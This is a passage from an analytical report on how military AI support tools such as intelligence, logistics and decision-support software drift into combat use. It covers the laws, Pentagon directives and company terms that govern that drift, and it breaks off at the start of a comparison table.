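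Ukrainians quickly noticed the loss of U.S. intelligence. An officer told the Daily Herald that coordinates for HIMARS strikes had stopped arriving, which would let Russia move its supplies closer to the front. A retired officer quoted in The War Zone's *Ukraine Feeling Impact of U.S. Arms, Intel Pause* described less warning of dangerous aircraft and fewer chances to hit mobile targets. Another officer, speaking anonymously, told TIME that the pause had caused hundreds of Ukrainian deaths, but no published count supports this claim.

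The clearest change on the ground was in Kursk, a Russian region that Ukraine had invaded in August 2024. Ukraine once held about 514 square miles there, but by 12 March Russia had retaken slightly more than 70% of it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Did the US intel and military support pause lead to Russia's Kursk*. Ukraine had lost some of that land before the pause, but Russian troops began to advance much faster after 5 March, according to an Institute for the Study of War assessment relayed by Diakonov (2025) in *ISW*. The institute, an American research group, thought the pause might be one factor.

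Too much else changed at the same time to separate its effect:

- The United States had frozen military aid just before it stopped sharing intelligence.
- About 12,000 North Korean troops had been helping Russia in the region since October.
- Russian drones had been attacking the main Ukrainian supply road.
- On 8 March Russian soldiers who had crawled through a disused gas pipeline came out behind Ukrainian lines.

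Part of the intelligence cut may have started before the official pause, because the officer who described the missing HIMARS coordinates said they had stopped "in recent weeks". UNN's *ISW analyzed whether the activation of the Russian Federation in Kursk* relays the Institute for the Study of War's view that a direct link between the pause and Ukraine's losses was not obvious. George Barros, an analyst at the institute, told the Washington Examiner that "correlation is not causation".

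Russia made no breakthrough like the one in Kursk on the rest of the front that week, which is limited evidence that losing the intelligence was not enough by itself to make a position collapse. The loss may still have sped up a collapse that had other causes. Ukraine did not recover the ground when sharing resumed, but this reveals little about the effect of the pause, because retaking a town requires more than satellite pictures.

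The pause in American intelligence sharing cut off satellite images, intercepted signals and human analysis along with anything AI had produced, so it doesn't show the effect of AI alone. It is also only weak evidence on whether the intelligence provoked Russia. If American intelligence was driving Russia to escalate, Russia might have eased off during the pause. Instead it pressed its attack, and Kremlin officials said they meant to exploit the suspension of aid. But the pause lasted only about a week, which is too short to show how Russia would respond to a lasting withdrawal.

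### When giving intelligence makes a state a party

A state that joins a war becomes a party to the conflict, and its armed forces become lawful targets for the other side. People often call such a state a co-belligerent, but Grignon (2025), in *"Co-belligerency" or when does a State become a party*, points out that the law of armed conflict has no such concept. A conflict between two states begins when one uses armed force against the other. In Grignon's view, sending arms to Ukraine does not meet that test.

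Intelligence is harder to classify because it ranges from a general warning to the coordinates for a missile. Marchant (2022), in *Intelligence Sharing and Ukraine*, stresses that the type matters. According to Jones, the legal scholar Michael Schmitt concluded that the United States would not become a party to the conflict by telling Ukraine about Russia's intentions, plan of attack or supplies. Government lawyers and scholars placed the main limit at directly supporting targeting or taking part in targeting decisions.

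Wentker (2024), in *Identifying co-parties to armed conflict in international law*, lists military intelligence among the kinds of support that raise the question of whether the supporting state has become a party to the conflict. Two obvious factors are how directly the help contributes to a particular attack and how closely the two armies coordinate. By those measures, warning Ukraine of the invasion looks very different from charting a drone's route to Toropets. But there is no agreed test, and Orakhelashvili, in *Legal arguments and political cost*, questions the whole "co-party" approach.

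A state can also give up its neutrality without joining the war. Schmitt writes in Articles of War's *Ukraine Symposium* that sharing intelligence breaches traditional neutrality law, but that the breach alone does not make a state a party to the war. Schmid argues in *Optional but not qualified* that most states may now choose to be "non-belligerent", meaning neither neutral nor a party. Even if the United States had become a party, Russia would not have gained a right to attack it, because the UN Charter allows states to help a victim of aggression defend itself, by force if necessary.

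No court is likely to settle the matter during a war, so Russia's leaders decide for themselves how to treat American help. The legal language may still matter to them. *Moving red lines*, an article on international law in this war, argues that legal categories can stabilise what adversaries expect of each other even when the adversaries dispute those categories. The term "point of interest" may be a weak legal distinction, but it signalled that Washington wanted to stay out of the fighting and gave Moscow a reason not to respond, if Moscow wanted one.

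### What Russia threatened and what it did

In April 2022 Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, said he wanted Russia weakened so that it could not repeat such an invasion. Russian officials made nuclear threats that month and the next, but did not carry them out.

The danger was probably greater that October, when the United States intercepted a message from Russia's commander in Ukraine. According to Jones, the message raised the possibility of using a tactical nuclear weapon to stop Ukrainian troops from crossing the Dnipro and heading for Crimea. American analysts had put the chance of nuclear use at 5 to 10%, and feared it would rise to 50% if Russia's lines collapsed. The Ukrainian advance stopped at the river.

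In September 2024, Putin argued that Ukraine could not fire Western long-range missiles into Russia without NATO's satellite intelligence and personnel, and that allowing such strikes would put NATO countries at war with Russia. Two months later, President Biden allowed them. Russia loosened its nuclear doctrine and fired a new type of missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, but it did not attack a NATO country.

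Russia has not carried out these threats, but it has taken other action against Ukraine's supporters. Western officials blame Russian intelligence for parcels that caught fire at depots in Germany, Poland and Britain in July 2024. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Such acts can count as escalation even though they did not lead to war between Russia and NATO.

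Russian fighters have also endangered the aircraft that collect intelligence near Ukraine. In September 2022 a Russian fighter pilot fired a missile at a British surveillance plane over the Black Sea but missed. Planes of this type can carry about 30 people. Russia blamed a technical fault, but the BBC reported a year later that the pilot had misread an ambiguous order as permission to fire. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an uncrewed American drone over the same sea and brought it down, and the United States did not retaliate. In Lin-Greenberg's experiments, officers were much more restrained after losing a drone than after losing a crew, which suggests that a hit on the British plane could have led to a far worse crisis.

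### Why there has been no direct war

Some observers conclude that intelligence support is safe. Russia was already struggling against Ukraine's army and had little to gain from fighting NATO too. The political scientist Robert Farley, whom Jones quotes, considered such a war "more than unwise" for Russia. The United States also repeatedly exceeded its own limits without provoking a Russian attack.

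But this record only covers support that grew gradually. Biden's officials took a small step, watched Russia's response and then decided whether to take another. The same help might have been much more dangerous if they had offered all of it in the first week. Russia's restraint after earlier steps also does not show how it would respond to another one.

Deterrence explains more of what Russia did. In March 2022 Russian missiles struck a training base at Yavoriv in western Ukraine, about 25 kilometres from the Polish border, and killed dozens of people. Russia was clearly willing to attack foreign support for Ukraine close to NATO territory. But it has not openly bombed the Polish airport through which much of the aid passes, or the base in Wiesbaden. The most likely reasons are NATO's promise of collective defence and its nuclear weapons. If so, a country without such protection would run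 a much greater risk by giving the same help. Deterrence also worked on the United States, whose officials set limits because they feared Russia's nuclear weapons.

The risk may also have been real, and both sides lucky. The missile over the Black Sea could have hit, and Russia's lines could have collapsed in October 2022. Nearly five years without a direct war makes a very high risk less plausible, but it is only weak evidence for a small risk over a serious one. If the chance of a direct war was a constant 0.5% a year, the chance of five years without one would be about 98%. At 5% a year it would be 77%, and at 20% it would be 33%. Someone who thought these three rates equally likely in 2022 should now consider them about 47%, 37% and 16% likely.

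A combination of deterrence and luck fits the evidence better than the claim that the support was safe. Western intelligence helped Ukraine advance, and the most alarming nuclear estimate of the war concerned what Russia might do if that advance continued. Intelligence could therefore raise the risk of escalation by making Ukraine more successful, even if Russia never objected to the sharing itself.

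AI probably added to this risk mainly by helping Ukraine find more targets faster. Putin's 2024 warning was about satellites, long-range missiles and the people who program them, not image-recognition software. When Ukraine strikes a depot, Russia usually can't tell whether a person or an algorithm found it.

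## Logistics systems and the infrastructure behind them

Combat depends on logistics. When Ukraine blows up an ammunition depot, for example, Russian guns nearby may soon have less to fire. Yet armies usually present logistics as one of the safest uses of AI, and researchers have studied it less than intelligence or targeting. Only two of the 18 tasks on UNIDIR's map of upstream work are logistics tasks. People also use the word "logistics" for very different software, from programs that predict when a pump will fail to programs that decide which aircraft will bomb which building.

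### Predicting when an aircraft will break

The US Air Force's official system for predictive maintenance is PANDA, short for Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant. Maintenance crews traditionally repair a part after it fails or replace it on a fixed schedule, whatever its condition. Predictive maintenance works differently:

1. Sensors record how a part is behaving, and software combines the readings with years of repair records.
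2. The software estimates which parts are close to failing and alerts the maintenance crew.
3. The crew decides whether to act on the alert, and replaces the part before it breaks if a spare is available.

Hardin writes in the Air Force article *Rapid Sustainment Office's CBM+ artificial intelligence toolkit* that PANDA covers 16 aircraft communities and routinely produces more than 30,000 recommendations and alerts. The Air Force later raised the ceiling on its contract with PANDA's developer, C3 AI, from $100 million to $450 million, according to GovCon Wire's *Air Force Awards $450M Contract Modification to C3 AI*.

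The known benefits of predictive maintenance are modest. Air Force officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, that it had saved $5 million in two years on ten B-1 bombers, or about $250,000 per bomber a year. On eight C-5 cargo aircraft, it avoided 84 hours of unscheduled work in just under two years, or about ten hours per aircraft. Army officials said sensors had caught a failing gearbox on an Apache attack helicopter, which may have saved two lives. But GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) found that the services generally had no way to measure how well predictive maintenance worked, and that a shortage of spare parts limited its use on the B-1. GAO's recommendations that the Air Force set measurable goals and monitor results were still open in January 2026. That summer, officials said most of the service's AI maintenance projects were still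 experiments or market research, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment* (2026).

No public account describes anyone using PANDA or a similar program to select or attack a target, and it probably hasn't happened. Maven's software already analyzed people and vehicles that a commander might want to attack, whereas maintenance software assesses the condition of an army's own equipment. To use maintenance software for targeting, an army would have to replace the software's data and retrain its models, in effect building a different system.

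Maintenance software could still affect strikes by making more weapons available. The Marine Corps told GAO that 18 months of predictive maintenance had raised the availability of its amphibious assault vehicles by 6%. With a similar gain, an air force that had 50 usable bombers would have 53, and could fly more attacks if it also had enough crews, bombs and targets. Nobody has published evidence that this has happened in a war.

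Software that maps supply chains could also be used for targeting. An Air Force official told DefenseScoop that companies offer language models to find "single points of failure or a choke point" in the supply of parts. A military could use the same analysis to choose which enemy factories to bomb. In 1943, American bombers attacked the ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt because analysts believed that much of German industry depended on them. There is no public evidence that an army has used an AI supply-chain tool to choose targets.

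During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, American planners used an early AI program called DART to help schedule the movement of troops and equipment to Saudi Arabia. It did not choose targets. The force it helped to assemble then fought a war, but DART was not the reason the United States had sent it.

### Fire Factory

Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (July 2023) reported that Israel was using AI to select targets for air strikes and "organize wartime logistics". The logistics program, called Fire Factory, takes targets that the military has already approved, calculates the munitions needed, ranks the targets, assigns them to aircraft and drones, and proposes a timetable. It can handle thousands of targets. An Israeli official said that people vet and approve each target and each plan. Sylvia (2025) dates Fire Factory's first use in combat to the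 2021 fighting in Gaza.

Little of this is logistics in the ordinary sense. Choosing the weapon belongs to the "target" step of the kill chain, although ground crews need to know which bombs to load and a timetable helps them prepare. RSIS's *The case for AI-based decision support systems oversight* classes Fire Factory as a decision-support system, along with Gospel and Lavender.

Whether Fire Factory also selects targets depends on how many aircraft are available. Suppose officers have approved 300 targets and the air force can attack 100 a day. The program's ranking then determines which 100 are attacked on the first day and, if a ceasefire begins that night, which 200 are spared. If the air force can attack all 300 at once, the ranking matters much less. The program would still influence the size of the bomb used on each target and the time of the attack, which can determine how many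 civilians die.

Fire Factory was built to plan air strikes, so it is a poor example of logistics software that drifted into combat. It could increase the number of strikes if slow planning had been limiting them. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) argues that AI lets armies plan and carry out attacks at a speed and scale that can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible. Supporters reply that such software could reduce casualties. As with Maven, much depends on whether planners use the time they save for more checks or more raids, and Israel has not published figures that would show this.

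By 2026 Israel was using a system called LOCHEM for this kind of work. Colonel Rotem Beshi, who commands the unit that manages it, told The Jerusalem Post that it handled all the planning for Israel's attacks on Iran and "helped decide priorities". He said that gathering some of the data for operational decisions now takes hours or minutes instead of days. He declined to explain how the system had affected the ranking of about 4,800 targets. His unit also works on defence. Early in the war, a ballistic missile warning could cover an area with two million people, and better analysis later cut this to 900,000 or fewer.

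### From carrying shells to carrying guns

Ukraine's ground robots are a much clearer case of support equipment moving into combat. Most are small vehicles that take ammunition, food and water to the front and bring wounded soldiers back, on roads where Russian drones attack anything that moves. Their use has grown quickly. The 2025 figure below comes from *Ukraine's Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (Kabachynskyi, 2026) and may include some combat missions. The other figures cover only supply and evacuation, and come from *Robots at work* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) and *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* (UNITED24 Media).

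| Month | Robot missions |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2,931 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 |
| May 2026 | 14,059 |
| August 2026 | 25,143 |
| November 2026 | 31,769 |

In one brigade, robots handle 70% of frontline supply, according to Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*.

Some of the robots now fight. The Lowy Institute also relays a report that a robot with a machine gun held a position for about 45 days. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine turns old BTR into rolling bomb* that troops turned an old armoured personnel carrier into a remote-controlled bomb and drove it into Russian lines. Russian sources cited in Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* say Ukraine sent 28 armed robots against Russian positions near Lyman in November 2026, some with grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons and others packed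 with explosives. Axe (2026) writes in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that no soldiers went with them and that Russian drones stopped the attack.

Armed missions are still a small share of the total, though the ministry's monthly figures don't count them separately. Tencore, a manufacturer that has delivered more than 4,000 robots, said that "a very small number" of its machines were in combat roles and that combat missions were increasing every month (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*). The 28 robots at Lyman equal less than 3% of the number of supply and evacuation missions that Ukraine completed on an average day that November.

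The robots' change of use is little evidence about AI, because people steer most of them by remote control. A newer model drives itself. Soldiers scan a route with a laser to build a three-dimensional map, and the robot then follows the route for almost 20 kilometres while its crew watches for mines and drones (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*). AI drives this model but has no part in choosing targets.

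The robots changed roles so easily because a vehicle that can carry a crate of ammunition can also carry a gun. At a Paris arms fair in June 2026, Tencore showed its Termit robot, which Ukrainian units use for supply, fitted with a remote weapon station. Self-driving software could also be moved from supply to combat without any change to its code, since it works the same way whether the cargo is water or explosives. For now, this is hard to do because the route must be scanned first, and soldiers can't easily take a laser scanner through enemy positions.

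Ground robots are targets even when they carry only supplies. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, and that the losses have forced Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The Ukrainian General Staff gives a lower total of 3,213 since 2022. If the claim about Russian supply runs is right, supply robots had been keeping people out of danger, which is a benefit whatever else armies use them for.

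### Faster supply and shorter warning

Logistics software might also make war more likely by shortening the warning that a rival gets. An army needs time to call up troops, load trains and move fuel, and its rival can use that time to prepare or negotiate. If state B needs 10 days to mobilise and notices as soon as state A begins, B will be ready in time only if A also takes at least 10 days.

| Time A needs to mobilise | How long B can wait and still be ready in time |
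|---|---|
| 21 days | 11 days |
| 12 days | 2 days |
| 7 days | B must start 3 days before A does |

In the last row, B has to act on suspicion alone, and A may then see B's mobilisation as the start of an attack. Faster software on both sides doesn't fully solve this. If both cut their original times to a third, A needs 7 days and B a little over 3, so B can wait less than 4 days before acting, instead of 11.

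But software can shorten only part of the process. It can produce a transport plan in an hour instead of a week, but it can't make the trains run faster, and most armies prepare their main plans in peacetime anyway. Speed can also make a defender calmer. A state that can reinforce its border in three days can keep its troops in barracks during a crisis, where they are less likely to alarm other states.

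The argument also applies to supplies that an army moves early because software forecasts demand. Suppose the software predicts a fuel shortage during a winter exercise and recommends sending 200 tankers towards the border. A rival would see the tankers on satellite images without knowing about the forecast. Intelligence services watch for such movements. In January 2022, American officials correctly took reports that Russia had moved blood supplies close to Ukraine as a sign that its troops were getting ready to fight. If an army moved blood as a routine precaution because software recommended it, a rival could wrongly reach the same conclusion.

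The mobilisations of 1914 are the classic historical test. Russia's army took weeks to assemble, and Germany planned to use that time to defeat France before turning east. On 29 July Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilisation, then cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the German emperor, Wilhelm II. He approved it again the next day, after his advisers argued that mobilising only part of the army would wreck the plan for mobilising all of it. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. Its plan required troops to attack the Belgian city of Liège within days, so German mobilisation was almost the same as invasion.

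The historian A. J. P. Taylor called the result "war by timetable". His best evidence is an exchange on 1 August, when Wilhelm asked to send the whole army east and leave France alone. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. But Hermann von Staabs, a general who had run the army's railway section, later argued that the railways could have moved the army east. The historian Marc Trachtenberg objects more broadly that leaders in 1914 understood that mobilisation meant war and chose it anyway. The Tsar's cancellation supports Trachtenberg by showing that a ruler could stop a mobilisation. His reversal the next day suggests that rigid plans still added to the pressure. The timetables probably made the crisis harder to stop, but they didn't create it.

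AI in logistics could make war more or less likely. German leaders feared that new railways would let Russia mobilise much faster by about 1917, which gave some of them a reason to prefer war sooner. A state that expects its rival's logistics to improve greatly could reason the same way. But software that can rebuild a transport plan overnight would have made Moltke's answer in 1914, that the army's deployment could not be redirected, much less convincing. Such software could give leaders smaller and less threatening options, such as reinforcing one border without preparing to attack across another.

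No state is known to have mobilised or attacked because AI had sped up a rival's supply or moved the rival's stock early. But many of these tools are still experimental in 2026, so this is only weak evidence about what mature systems would do.

### Data centres as targets

Support software also needs computers, and armies increasingly rent them from companies that serve civilians. Early on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone damaged a third data centre, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby, according to Amazon's account in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a nearby strike, so Iran may not have damaged that building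 on purpose.

Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres interrupted banking and payments (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). They knocked out two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's Emirati region. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*).

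Iran said it had targeted Amazon deliberately. On 31 March its state media threatened American companies including Microsoft, Google, Palantir and Nvidia, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* (2026). Two days later Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai and an Amazon one in Bahrain. Their statement, quoted in bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026), described the attacks as a response to the killing of Iranians and said they aimed at "disabling the terror machine". The Guards therefore gave both revenge and a military purpose as reasons, but the statement doesn't show how much each mattered.

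It is plausible that Iran struck Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and the UAE for a military purpose. The US military used Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of the language model Claude, and possibly other systems, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. But no public evidence shows that the data centres that were hit were used for military work, and the United States has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its operations. Iran also had other reasons to attack, since both countries host American forces and an Amazon data centre is a well-known American asset that is much easier to damage than an air base with missile defences.

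Attacking a new kind of civilian target in countries outside the original fighting could well count as escalation by RAND's definition. But it isn't clear that AI caused the attacks, because Iran might have attacked the same data centres if they had held only email and payroll records. In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, an Atlantic Council study, Kunertova (2026) lists data centres among the parts of a military AI system that an enemy can attack, but concludes that thresholds for escalation will depend on physical effects and not on whether a system uses AI.

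The attacks also suggest that the entanglement problem extends to civilians. When an army and a bank rent space from the same cloud company, an enemy usually can't tell which building holds the army's data. It may attack all of them, or use the army's presence as an excuse to attack the bank. Moving even harmless military office software to a commercial cloud can therefore expose uninvolved civilians to attack, including those in a third country that only hosts the servers.

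## Where laws, military directives and company terms draw the line

Laws, military directives and company terms of use all separate support from combat, but they draw the line in different places. Its position determines whom an enemy may lawfully attack, which software needs a legal review and what a supplier will sell. Most of these rules provide no reliable way to detect when an army moves a system from support to combat.

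### Civilians who supply intelligence

The law of armed conflict allows an enemy to attack soldiers in supply and intelligence units as well as infantry. The difference between support and combat matters mainly for civilians, such as contract engineers who run an army's software. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

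The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes these rules, published guidance in 2009 on what direct participation means. An act has to meet three conditions:

1. It is likely to harm one side's military operations, or to cause death, injury or destruction among people and objects that the law protects.
2. It causes that harm in a single step, or is an integral part of a coordinated operation that does.
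3. Its purpose is to help one side at the expense of the other.

By this test, a civilian driver takes a direct part in hostilities by delivering shells to a gun at the front, but not by moving them from a factory to a port. The same distinction applies to intelligence. A contractor who sends the gun crew the coordinates of the lorry under the trees is taking part in that attack, but compiling a general survey of the region's roads does not count as taking part.

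The law is harder to apply to software engineers. An engineer who trains an image-recognition model that an army later uses in hundreds of attacks resembles a worker in an arms factory, but one who retrains it overnight for a single planned attack is much closer to a contractor who supplies the target's coordinates. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt has criticised the condition that an act must cause harm in a single step as too narrow, because it could protect a civilian who assembles roadside bombs from attack.

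The test looks at what a person did, so it can follow a change of use without anyone relabelling the software. But the enemy has to apply it from a distance and usually can't see which engineer did what. It also says nothing about whether the software itself is lawful, which is a matter for weapons reviews. (Whether a state that supplies intelligence joins a war is a separate question, as in Ukraine.)

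### Whether a target list needs a weapons review

Article 36 of the same treaty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. A new missile clearly needs this review, but it is less clear that software for choosing the missile's target does.

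The ICRC thinks that decision-support software often counts as a "means" or "method" of warfare. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain its reasoning in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The ICRC considers software a means if it is part of a weapon platform, and a method if it influences how an army uses its weapons. Blanchard and Bruun add that states and experts have yet to address the issue systematically.

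A state could limit weapons reviews to software whose output goes to the people who plan attacks. Lavender would then need a review, but the US Air Force's maintenance software would not. This limit responds to a fair objection to reviewing everything, which is that a broad reading of the requirement could also cover maps, radios and weather forecasts, since they all influence where bombs fall. Another objection is that a review examines what a weapon does to people, and a list of targets does nothing until someone fires.

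The word "method" matters because it can extend a review to changes in how software is used. When the Israeli army reportedly let officers adopt Lavender's lists, a review of methods could have covered the order allowing this, though a review of the software alone might have found nothing new.

Article 36 did not require Israel to review Lavender or the United States to review Maven, because neither country has joined the protocol. US policy requires legal reviews of weapons anyway, but the military decides what counts as a weapon. Even in a state that accepts the ICRC's reading, lawyers can review a new use of a surveillance tool only if someone tells them about it.

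### American policy and the UN

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, covers autonomy in weapon systems. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use. A weapon that only finds or ranks potential targets for an operator is semi-autonomous and doesn't need that approval. The directive doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons.

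General Donahue considers Maven a weapons system. If the Pentagon agreed, Maven would probably count as semi-autonomous because officers still choose the targets, so little would change in practice.

The directive requires a new review of an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions or targets change substantially. No similar requirement applies to a surveillance program that moves into targeting but leaves the final choice to an officer, as Maven did.

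The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is much broader. It covers decision support, intelligence and even payroll. The more than 50 states that have endorsed it agreed to give military AI explicit, well-defined uses, test it throughout its life and train staff to resist automation bias. To define a system's uses, a state would have to write them down, and researchers need that record to show that the use has changed. But the declaration isn't binding, and no outside body checks whether states comply.

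In 2026 American policy moved towards fewer limits. On 9 January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's AI contracts, which left suppliers less room to set their own limits. Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover most support software, so the remaining limits on that software come mainly from the law of armed conflict and commanders' orders. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a declaration on military AI, but the United States and China declined.

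The UN treats autonomous weapons and other military AI as separate subjects. General Assembly resolution 79/239, from December 2024, asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views on military AI, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. A December 2025 resolution provided for three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026. Such talks may help states agree on terms, but they are still a long way from producing a rule that binds armies.

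### One set of rules or two

Blanchard and Bruun ask whether governments should treat autonomous weapons and decision-support systems as separate subjects. They divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons work only in the third phase. Decision-support systems can work in all four, although their use in setting goals is still largely aspirational.

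The two kinds of system also cause harm differently. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a soldier attacks unless something stops it, while the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to an attack only if a person believes it and acts on it. Autonomous weapons therefore need limits on where, when and against what they can operate, and decision-support systems need users who can challenge their output and have time to do so.

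But the same machine can belong to both categories. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire, and an automatic mode, in which it fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun also warn that a decision-support system becomes an autonomous weapon in practice if its operator passively approves whatever it recommends.

This overlap is the best argument for one set of rules, since two sets could contradict each other or let an army choose the more lenient one. Diplomats have also spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons and learned a lot about human control that applies to both.

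The argument for separate rules for decision support is mostly about scope. The main UN group on autonomous weapons takes no position on technology, and its subject can include systems without AI, so it could overlook problems specific to AI. If it tried to cover decision support as well, it would have to choose between a narrow set of targeting tools and a huge subject that includes supply chains and conflict forecasting. Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider a dedicated process for decision support that builds on the earlier work, though they think any of the options is defensible.

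A common rule makes most sense for the decision to attack, where the Patriot's two modes differ by one human action, and little sense for software that orders spare parts. Dorsey and Bo also want regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons, because they think the debate has neglected the risks of decision support.

### Google and OpenAI move their limits

In March 2018 Google said that its software for Maven flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* recounts that more than 3,000 employees disagreed and wrote in a letter that "Google should not be in the business of war". If Manson is right that targeting was Maven's aim from the start, Google described the software's first task but not its purpose.

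That June Google published principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to cause or directly facilitate injury to people. It said it would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. The principles did not settle whether work like Maven was allowed, because software that labels lorries has many purposes, and people could disagree about whether it "directly" facilitates an attack.

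Google removed its list of banned AI uses in February 2025 and instead promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. That December, Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for language models.

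OpenAI started with a stricter usage policy, which until January 2024 banned "military and warfare" uses, a term broad enough to cover an army's supply planning. The company then dropped those words but kept a ban on using its services to harm people or develop weapons. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the arms company Anduril on defences against drones.

In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for all lawful purposes. It said its technology would not direct autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. The published contract terms on weapons relied partly on existing rules, including Directive 3000.09. They barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy required human control.

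Both companies once had rules that could have kept them out of at least some targeting support, but by 2026 neither had a general rule against it. The companies changed these limits openly, so this isn't a case of software gradually moving into combat use unnoticed. But it shows that a company can drop a voluntary limit when it no longer wants it or when a large customer objects.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

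The Pentagon tried to exclude Anthropic from military work after the company refused to give up its last two limits on the use of its model, Claude, which banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The main facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations.

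In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out. The Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

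Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. It said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also said existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. It accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The government argued that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, likewise objected to a company "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the main memorandum, also said Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. The objection to a private veto is a serious argument about democratic control, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. But it is a clearer reason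 to choose another supplier than to call Anthropic a security risk.

The courts disagreed about the designation, partly because they applied different laws:

- On 27 August the California court ruled largely for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that one of the two designations broke a law aimed at sabotage by adversaries. It also found that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.
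- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that this broader law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon could not rely for ever on models "trapped in amber".

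Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deceptive or subversive acts and did not apply to a company that openly enforced its terms. She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same treatment.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

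Neither of Anthropic's limits kept Claude out of targeting support. Maven used Claude in the war with Iran, but officers made the final decisions, so this was not lethal autonomous warfare. Even perfect enforcement of the limits would not have prevented a strike that officers had approved, such as the one on the school in Minab. The biggest public fight over a company's military AI terms was therefore about the most autonomous combat uses, and both sides accepted many of the uses between surveillance and autonomous attack.

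### Who would notice a change of use

Suppose an army buys a program that ranks surveillance detections for analysts, and a year later its officers start choosing targets from the top of the list. Laws, military directives and company terms differ in whether they cover the program and in who could discover the change in its use.

| Rule | Does it cover the ranking program? | Who could notice the change |
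|---|---|---|
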